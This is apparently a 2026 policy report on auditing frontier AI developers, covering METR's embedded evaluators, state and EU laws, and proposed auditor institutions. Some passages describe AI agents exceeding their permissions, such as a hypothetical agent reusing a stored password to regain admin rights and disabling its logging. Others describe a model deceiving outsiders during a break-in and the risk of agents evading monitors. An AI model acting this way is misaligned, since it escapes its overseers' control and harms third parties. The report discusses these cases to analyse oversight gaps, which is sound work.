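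METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. Most of its money comes from foundations, individuals and other donors, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. But it uses free tokens from AI companies for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. If a company withdrew them, METR's other work would become harder too, so METR has some of the operational dependence that Anthropic wants evaluators to avoid.

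Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. This could produce far more evaluators than METR can, but it also gives Accenture a large commercial interest in a good relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for their work. It set a target of 15 December for proposing how governments could support them.

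### Independence from the company

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The evidence for closeness is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

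Embedding evaluators with a safety team could strengthen these ties. After sharing an office for months, evaluators will come to like some of the team's members and may start to see problems the way the team does. They may also hesitate to embarrass people who have been generous with their time. This can weaken an audit even if nobody lies or gives an order.

METR's work offers some evidence that it has not been captured. It publicly rejected Anthropic's reading of an employee survey, and it found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed a warning threshold that the company had told the public it had not reached. A captured evaluator would have had little reason to publish either finding. But METR's own account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that relationships can influence which criticisms it makes, and outsiders can't tell how many it dropped.

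Choosing evaluators with no connection to the industry would partly solve the problem of independence, but it would rule out many qualified people. Few people can recognise a flawed test of a frontier model, and many of them have worked at or alongside the companies that build such models. Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, though neither measure would cover friendships.

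The point about authority is stronger, and METR can't fix it by behaving well. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't choose to end its supervision, while Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement. METR's main leverage is its right to publish, which can embarrass a company but doesn't let METR demand a document or delay a release.

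### Evidence the public can't see

The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust that METR weighed conflicting evidence well, as well as trusting that it was honest about what the evidence contained, which is all a single decisive document would have required.

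Cotra (2026) draws the same distinction in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, accepting that outside scientists will usually have to trust evaluators not to lie. But Cotra thinks these scientists should be able to form their own views on the difficult questions, and they need most of the evidence to do so. Published evidence also shows whether an evaluator is competent, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

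Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. The acceleration assessment, published six weeks after her essay, fell well short of this standard.

Anthropic's worry about speeding up its competitors is a serious reason to redact research methods, but a much weaker reason to redact safety practices. Cotra notes that competitors find it socially and legally hard to share detailed information privately, so they mostly learn about each other's methods from public documents. A detailed account of how a company monitors its agents could help its rivals monitor theirs, although some details would also help an agent or attacker evade the monitors.

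Evidence withheld from the public can still be shared with a smaller group. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions if they were a condition of it, but wants Congress to subpoena the full text. A regulator with qualified staff and the full text could check METR's reasoning without revealing the redacted material to Anthropic's competitors. The public would still have to trust others' judgment, but not METR's alone.

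### Too few people, and a target for thieves

Six evaluators at one company are a small group for the amount of work. A statement quoted in *The situation we are in* describes METR and other independent organisations as "woefully under-resourced". These organisations were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, answer developers' safety claims and carry out all the assessments companies and governments wanted, while developing the science behind those assessments.

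More staff would help only if they knew what to test. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in remarks reported by EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise suited to each system. An AI agent combines a model with other software, and better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model may underestimate the agent. Solaiman also said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights.

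Developers have good reason to be nervous about such requests, since every outsider with sensitive access gives thieves another possible way in. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a large amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information got out in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

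METR already had strict confidentiality rules, with six levels described in its February policy (METR, 2026). It gives every non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can use it or read its answers. Staff have to be careful even about saying that METR doesn't have access to something, since a pattern of denials could reveal what it does have. The policy also warns them against betting in public prediction markets on subjects where they might have inside knowledge.

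These precautions make it easier for a company to give METR access, but they limit what METR's staff can say. METR asks them to avoid remarks such as that no company is close to having a particular ability, except in official statements. Any comment on a developer has to rest on public information. The public can therefore expect few informal warnings from the outsiders who know most, which makes the formal right to publish more important.

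Giving evaluators company laptops may reduce the risk of sensitive material being stolen from the auditor, because more of it can stay on the developer's systems. But it could also let the developer see which files an evaluator opens. That would matter little in a review of benchmark scores, but more in an investigation into whether managers had hidden an incident.

### Whether there are claims to verify

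Cotra's most basic objection is to verification itself. Her September essay argued that talk of auditing AI companies was getting ahead of the science. An auditor needs a definite claim and an agreed way to check it. Companies' claims about loss of control are too general to prove or disprove cleanly, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. When a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on them. No company's public claims cover all the important questions.

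Cotra thinks outside investigators should spend less time checking companies' safety cases and more time producing evidence. They would start with a hypothesis about risk, look for different ways to test it and publish as much as they could. Companies and independent scientists could then work towards shared standards, which Cotra thinks will eventually have to apply across the industry and between countries.

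METR's two larger projects in 2026 were already close to this. METR investigated whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment and how much AI was accelerating research, and it did not need a company to state the right claim first in either case. Such investigations can also find dangers that a company left out of its safety case.

Even so, some claims are specific enough to check now. An auditor with the right logs could find out whether a company's monitoring covers all its internal agents, or whether a particular executive approved a decision.

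Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to go beyond verifying claims and judge a company's practices against its own policies, relevant regulations and industry best practice. This gives auditors standards to apply before the science is settled, but many of those standards are vague too, and a higher assurance level doesn't make a vague claim more useful.

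## What the law now requires of frontier developers

METR has access to Anthropic only with the company's consent, but legal duties apply whether or not a developer agrees to them. Three US states have passed laws for frontier developers since September 2025, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. All four laws require developers to manage the most severe risks from their models and to report serious incidents. Only Illinois requires an annual audit, and only the EU's regulator can order a model off the market because of its risks.

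### Who the laws cover

California acted first, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the version legislators passed that June would have barred the release of models posing certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated an amendment as a condition of signing, and by March 2026 the law closely matched California's, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals.

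Illinois passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI has endorsed the three nearly identical laws as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

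In all three states, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Smaller frontier developers must still report critical incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each state covers only large developers. A startup that has raised billions but has little revenue could train a frontier model, fail to report a critical incident and face no fine under these clauses.

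The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The Act states the developer's duties briefly, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the details in its chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

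| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | 10²⁵ operations |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
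| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### What a developer must write and test

The states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

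SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail". None of the three states requires a specific test, sets a threshold or specifies how low the risk must be, so a developer can fully comply even if it sets its thresholds very high.

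The company must, however, follow its own framework. If the framework contains a deployment gate and the company releases a model that hasn't passed it, the state's attorney general can seek a fine. Companies' promises didn't have this legal force in 2023. The risk of a fine also gives a company a reason to promise less, and it can change its promises later. It could remove a pledge to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped from its scaling policy in February 2026, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days.

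A large developer must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. Because the developer may publish it on launch day, outsiders may have no time to examine it before people start using the model.

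"Deploy" here means making a model available to third parties, so a model that stays inside the company, like "Model 2" in Anthropic's August risk report, needs no transparency report. Instead, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois the responsible office must agree to it.

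The EU's AI Act is more specific about testing, requiring developers to evaluate models with systemic risk using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Signatories to the Code assess at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They report the results to the Commission's AI Office. They also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is a deployment gate, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

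### Which incidents a developer must report

The three states use the same four categories of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

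In New York and Illinois, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The categories leave out most of the incidents that worry alignment researchers, so the short deadlines matter less than they seem to. Nobody was hurt when Heron, the imaginary coding agent, used an engineer's stored password to regain its administrator rights. The company could argue that Heron had deceived no one, or that the episode didn't show a greater risk of catastrophe. Claude Mythos 5 did deceive people in its attack on an open-source project, but they were outsiders, and the fourth category covers only deception of the developer. On a plain reading, neither company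 would have had to report the incident.

The first category has a similar gap. If thieves copy the weights of a frontier model, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under that category until someone is hurt, and by then the thieves may have had the model for months. Under the EU's Code, a developer has five days to report a serious security breach of this kind, two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

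The American reports are exempt from public records laws. Each state will instead publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. California's is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's from January 2029. Officials can pass individual reports to other parts of government.

### The audit in Illinois

Illinois requires large frontier developers to have their safety practices independently audited. Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other US jurisdiction, including California and New York, requires this. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

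The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The act doesn't define "financial interest". It would clearly exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it would exclude a consulting firm that sells the developer other services, or a nonprofit that uses free tokens from the developer. The act also doesn't limit how many years a developer may keep the same auditor, or how soon an auditor's employee may take a job with the developer.

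The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect trade secrets or security, the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may forbid copying or restrict note-taking. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the models. An auditor might argue that it can't judge compliance without them, but a reluctant company could argue that neither counts as "materials".

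The auditor checks only whether the company has substantially complied with the section of the act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, misleading statements and redactions. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm compliance with companies' "own standards". The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor examines it only as far as the company's framework deals with incidents.

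Such an audit could miss the kind of weak reasoning that METR criticised in Anthropic's staff survey. If a framework required Anthropic to assess whether its model could automate research, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic had made the assessment and acted on it. The auditor could object to the reasoning, as METR did, only by treating a badly reasoned assessment as a failure to comply. The act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but best practices for frontier models are still unsettled.

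The report must list any material deviations from the requirements, explain them and recommend improvements. It must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power to do their jobs. It must also name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the method and the information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report. From these disclosures, readers would learn more about the auditor's access than they usually have from voluntary audits.

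Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. It must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

Even the regulators may not see the full report. They can ask for access, but the act makes that access "subject to the redactions" the company may make in public documents. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from disclosure, which implies legislators expected officials to obtain some. If officials can't, the state will rely on the auditor's judgment of the redacted evidence, much as the public now relies on METR's.

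A critical audit report would give the attorney general evidence that a company had broken its own framework, which is a violation. Receiving such a report isn't itself a violation, and the auditor can't impose a remedy. As the law firm Akerman observes, California and New York currently have no clear mechanism for checking whether companies follow their own frameworks.

### Whether a regulator can stop a release

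None of the state laws lets an official block a model because it seems too dangerous. New York and Illinois do forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and need not contain any evidence about the model's safety. The specific penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

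Akerman compares the Illinois law to US securities law, which makes companies disclose risks but leaves investors to decide whether to buy. The comparison works less well for catastrophic risk, because an investor who ignores a warning mostly loses their own money, while a model that helps someone make a weapon could harm people who never used it or read its system card.

SB 1047, a bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024, went further than SB 53. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out the earlier bill's requirements for safety procedures before training, annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours, and the ability to shut a model down completely, as well as its larger penalties linked to the cost of computing. Illinois has since adopted the audits and the 72-hour deadline.

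The European Commission has stronger powers, which it has been able to use since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so it will most likely use these powers after a model is on the market. A recall can stop a company from offering a model as a service, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

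### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

California chose to require disclosure rather than approval partly because legislators know too little to write good technical rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, proposed an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but may be too late to prevent harm if they wait for proof. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws.

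SB 53 relies more on trusting companies' statements than on verifying them. The state can compare a company's documents with one another and with incident reports, and it can fine the company for materially false or misleading statements, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But the act creates no auditor or inspector to routinely check whether the documents are accurate.

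Much of the checking may therefore depend on employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents. A company can't punish them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If a whistleblower shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois has similar protections, but the RAISE Act has none of its own. Whistleblowers can reveal what a document leaves out, but only if they notice the problem and are willing to risk reporting it.

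Singer and colleagues identify several decisions that California has yet to make, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework must be. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by January 2027, and both existing thresholds could become outdated. A more efficient developer might build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, while ordinary models may come to exceed that number. If the state accepts frameworks of a few general paragraphs, hardly any conduct could violate the duty to comply with them.

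The state also has to decide how to sort incident reports. If the office that receives them treats every report as urgent, it will have little time for the serious ones, but if it waits for a clear pattern, it may miss the first sign of a new danger. Singer and colleagues want California to obtain enough information about serious incidents, strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, and prepare for AI that fully automates its own development. Some contributors to their report have since moved to organisations with a stake in these choices. One member of the writing group now works for the state office that receives the incident reports, another works for Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

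New York left itself more room to adjust its requirements by creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. For instance, it could ask developers for more information after an incident without waiting for legislators to amend the act.

### What a $3 million fine deters

In its securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. The maximum fine in Illinois or New York equals about eight minutes of that revenue for a first violation. For a later violation, the maximum is $3 million, or about 23 minutes of revenue. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, $3 million is more than two days' revenue, so the cap is largest relative to revenue for the smallest companies it covers. The EU's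 maximum of 3% of annual revenue is about 11 days' revenue for any large company.

Revenue is only a rough yardstick for a penalty, because a company deciding whether to break a rule compares the penalty with what it would gain by breaking it. Suppose a framework requires a safety review that would delay a new model by a week, and the model would raise revenue by 1%. At Anthropic's rate of revenue, the delay would cost about $13 million. A company that cared only about money would skip the review even if it were certain to be fined $3 million.

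More generally, such a company obeys if

*p*(*F* + *L*) > *G*

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *F* is the fine, *L* is whatever else the company would lose if caught, and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. With an even chance of being caught and a gain of $13 million, the fine and other losses together would have to exceed $26 million. The fine supplies $3 million at most, so the other losses would have to come to more than $23 million.

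The attorney general might find several violations in one episode. One first violation and four later ones could bring $13 million in fines. But the laws don't specify how to count violations, and a court might treat a skipped review, an inaccurate transparency report and a misleading public statement as one violation or as three. The fines are better suited to enforcing duties that take less work. Writing an incident report takes little staff time, so a $1 million fine could easily outweigh the effort saved by not writing it, though perhaps not the benefit of avoiding embarrassment.

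Anthropic could quite possibly lose $23 million in other ways, since that is less than 0.2% of its revenue for the quarter, and losing a few large customers could cost more. But lost trust works as a penalty only if customers hear about the violation and care about it, and they are less likely to hear about it because incident reports are confidential.

Developers can also lose money in lawsuits. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the three acts, but the acts' duties add to those under other laws, and damages under those laws can exceed $3 million. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleged that the company had endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, and that the attack was a foreseeable result. A court may reject these allegations, but developers can no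 longer assume that a state will respond to a safety failure only with a capped fine for paperwork violations.

The threat of lawsuits could also discourage candour. If a company admits a weakness in a risk report, a plaintiff can quote it, so the company's lawyers may want the next report to disclose less. The state laws discourage this by forbidding misleading statements, but they don't require anything as detailed as Anthropic's August report.

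### The White House accord

The federal government has mostly relied on companies' cooperation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes it as opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting models before release, and that companies could choose whether to take part. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a draft federal bill would go further by making disclosure compulsory and providing for private auditors supervised by the government.

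On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to four layers of control. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team would check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would also assess the controls. An independent board committee would receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

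In some ways the accord asks for more than the states do. Its auditor assesses whether the controls work, while the one in Illinois mainly checks whether the company followed its own rules. The accord also calls for an independent board committee, which none of the three state laws requires. Its signatories committed to ensuring that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, a danger that the states' definition of a critical incident mostly doesn't cover.

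The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms similarly. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

State law could still give the accord some indirect force. If a developer told the public that an independent auditor was checking its controls against catastrophic risk, but had hired nobody, it would probably be making a misleading statement about how it manages that risk. California could fine it up to $1 million for the statement, but not for failing to hire the auditor.

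## Proposed institutions: who appoints, pays and oversees the auditors

From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to be audited annually. Each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, and the law gives nobody the power to stop a model after a bad audit. The table compares six of the alternatives that legislators, companies and campaign groups have proposed.

| Design | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Who sees the findings | Who can stop a model |
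|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | Developer | Developer | Mostly the developer, in its own framework | Developer; others may get a redacted copy | Nobody |
| Licensed private regulator | Developer, from a list of licence holders | Developer | Government sets the goal, the private regulator proposes the method | Developer and government | Government, in an emergency |
| Oversight board for auditors | Developer | Developer pays the auditor; a levy can fund the board | Board | Developer; the board can inspect the auditor's files | Nobody |
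| Public testing agency | Agency | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Agency | Agency | Agency |
| Evaluators assigned by a state | State | Depends on the law | State | Evaluators and probably the state | State, in an emergency |
| Insurer that demands audits | Insurer | Developer, through its premiums | Insurer | Insurer and developer | Nobody, but the insurer can refuse cover |

### Auditors hired by the developer

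The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the most detailed federal proposal and combines several of these designs. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no progress beyond referral to two committees by early September. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins.

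The bill imposes more duties on larger developers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish transparency reports and report critical incidents. If it has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, it must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the government.

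The yearly audit would resemble the one in Illinois, focusing on the company's own framework and applying the same rules on financial interests and fees. But the federal auditor would have a right to question staff and examine systems, which the Illinois act doesn't mention. Federal officials would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company couldn't pass by promising very little.

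This design makes it harder for a company to ignore its own rules unnoticed, but the company can shop for a lenient auditor. Even if the auditor's fee doesn't depend on this year's result, the auditor may be lenient in order to be hired again next year. To remove that incentive, someone other than the company would have to choose the auditor, a change that researchers have tested with pollution auditors in India.

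### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. In their scheme, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company must hire one of them. The private regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fail to deliver the outcome. Officials would need to know whether the private regulators were succeeding, but not how to test a frontier model.

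That is hard to judge when the outcome is that a rare catastrophe doesn't happen. Suppose a good regulator allows a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year and a lax one allows 2%. After five years, the good one has a 99% chance of a clean record, but the lax one still has a 90% chance. The government couldn't tell them apart by their results, and companies would have good reason to prefer the lax one if it was cheaper.

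The FRONTIER Act deals with this partly by having the government review an IVO's methods before licensing it. An applicant must submit a plan describing its tests, how it will keep them up to date and how it will get deficiencies corrected. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry before granting a licence. The IVO must then report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If Heron, the imaginary coding agent, disabled its logging tool during an assessment, the government would learn of it when the company's managers did.

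An IVO would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, which the yearly compliance audit doesn't do. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, a model with $200 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $100 billion. Many people would reject a 1% chance of such a disaster however large the benefits, especially if most of them went to the company's customers and shareholders. Estimates of a new model's benefits are also easy to inflate.

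The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified prove to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule gives IVOs a strong reason to be thorough, but also to list every weakness they can think of, which could obscure the serious ones. If only two or three firms have licences, officials may hesitate to revoke one. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the IVO market and its independence from the industry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

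IVOs would also take time to start work. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers must retain an IVO within a year of the first suitable licence. Even if officials granted that licence on the day they finished the rules, a developer could wait until about 18 months after the act became law to retain an IVO.

Virginia is considering a similar system but has not adopted one. Its HB 797, enacted in 2026, requires a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a bill, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Legislators could take up a bill early in 2027.

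### A board to oversee the auditors

After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board can register the firms that audit listed companies, write auditing standards, inspect the firms' work and punish bad auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the auditors have to satisfy the board as well as the client.

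California has adopted part of this model. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will convene working groups to set standards and procedures for IVOs. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and, according to the Transparency Coalition, bars anyone not listed from offering or conducting an AI audit. CIO Dive reported that the registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

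California's new AI laws mainly set rules for auditors, and neither appears to oblige a frontier developer to hire one, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that developers must now undergo audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 described the registry as preparation in case a later law required audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a separate state commission to write the standards. Legislators gave the job to an existing agency instead.

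Registration can keep out auditors with obvious conflicts of interest or no qualifications. It doesn't show whether a registered firm's audits are any good, which is why the accounting board also inspects completed work. But such a board can encourage auditors to follow a checklist. A firm that has carried out every required procedure can defend itself even if it missed the danger, while one that tries an unfamiliar test takes a risk. This matters more for AI than for accounting, because models change quickly and nobody yet knows which procedures belong on the list.

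Inspections also happen after the audit, and sometimes after harm has occurred. Germer (2026) argued in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an opinion column on the FRONTIER Act, that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen. Inspectors need the logs from a training run to check an auditor's reasoning about it.

### A public agency that can block a model

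In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that Congress require independent testing of the most powerful models and let the government block or delay dangerous ones. Quartz (2026) reported that the plan would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compared Anthropic's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft. It contrasted the plan with one OpenAI had published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator couldn't block a deployment.

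In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed barring developers from releasing a covered model until it passed an independent audit. The audit would confirm that the model met federal standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Her proposal, set out in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), is an outline of principles, not a bill.

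The FRONTIER Act gives the government a narrower power. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. An IVO that discovers such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Violating an order can cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

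These proposals differ in what happens when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. Under Cantwell's plan, the developer would have to wait until an auditor was satisfied. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to justify an order if the developer challenges it, so the model would usually stay in use when the evidence is uncertain. Uncertain cases will be common. Anthropic, for example, spent months unable to show whether its models' risk of helping people make biological weapons was low or high.

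An agency that can block models can stop a company from proceeding despite a danger everyone knows about, which is the most serious failure of the other designs. But it will also block safe models. If dangerous models are rare, even a good test may flag more safe models than dangerous ones. Companies would press the agency to ignore alarms, while the public would want it to act on every one. A government could also use the power to punish a company it disliked or protect one it favoured.

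### Evaluators assigned by the state

METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic only by invitation. A California bill, AB 1, would make such evaluators compulsory. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill, titled the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, on 7 December 2026. It is early in the legislative process and could change a great deal.

The *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) would place state-assigned evaluators inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. They would also have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within an hour if lives were in immediate danger. The bill would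 expand the definition of an incident to cover losses of control like those of summer 2026. It is unclear whether SB 53, the state's existing law, required a report even on the attack on Hugging Face.

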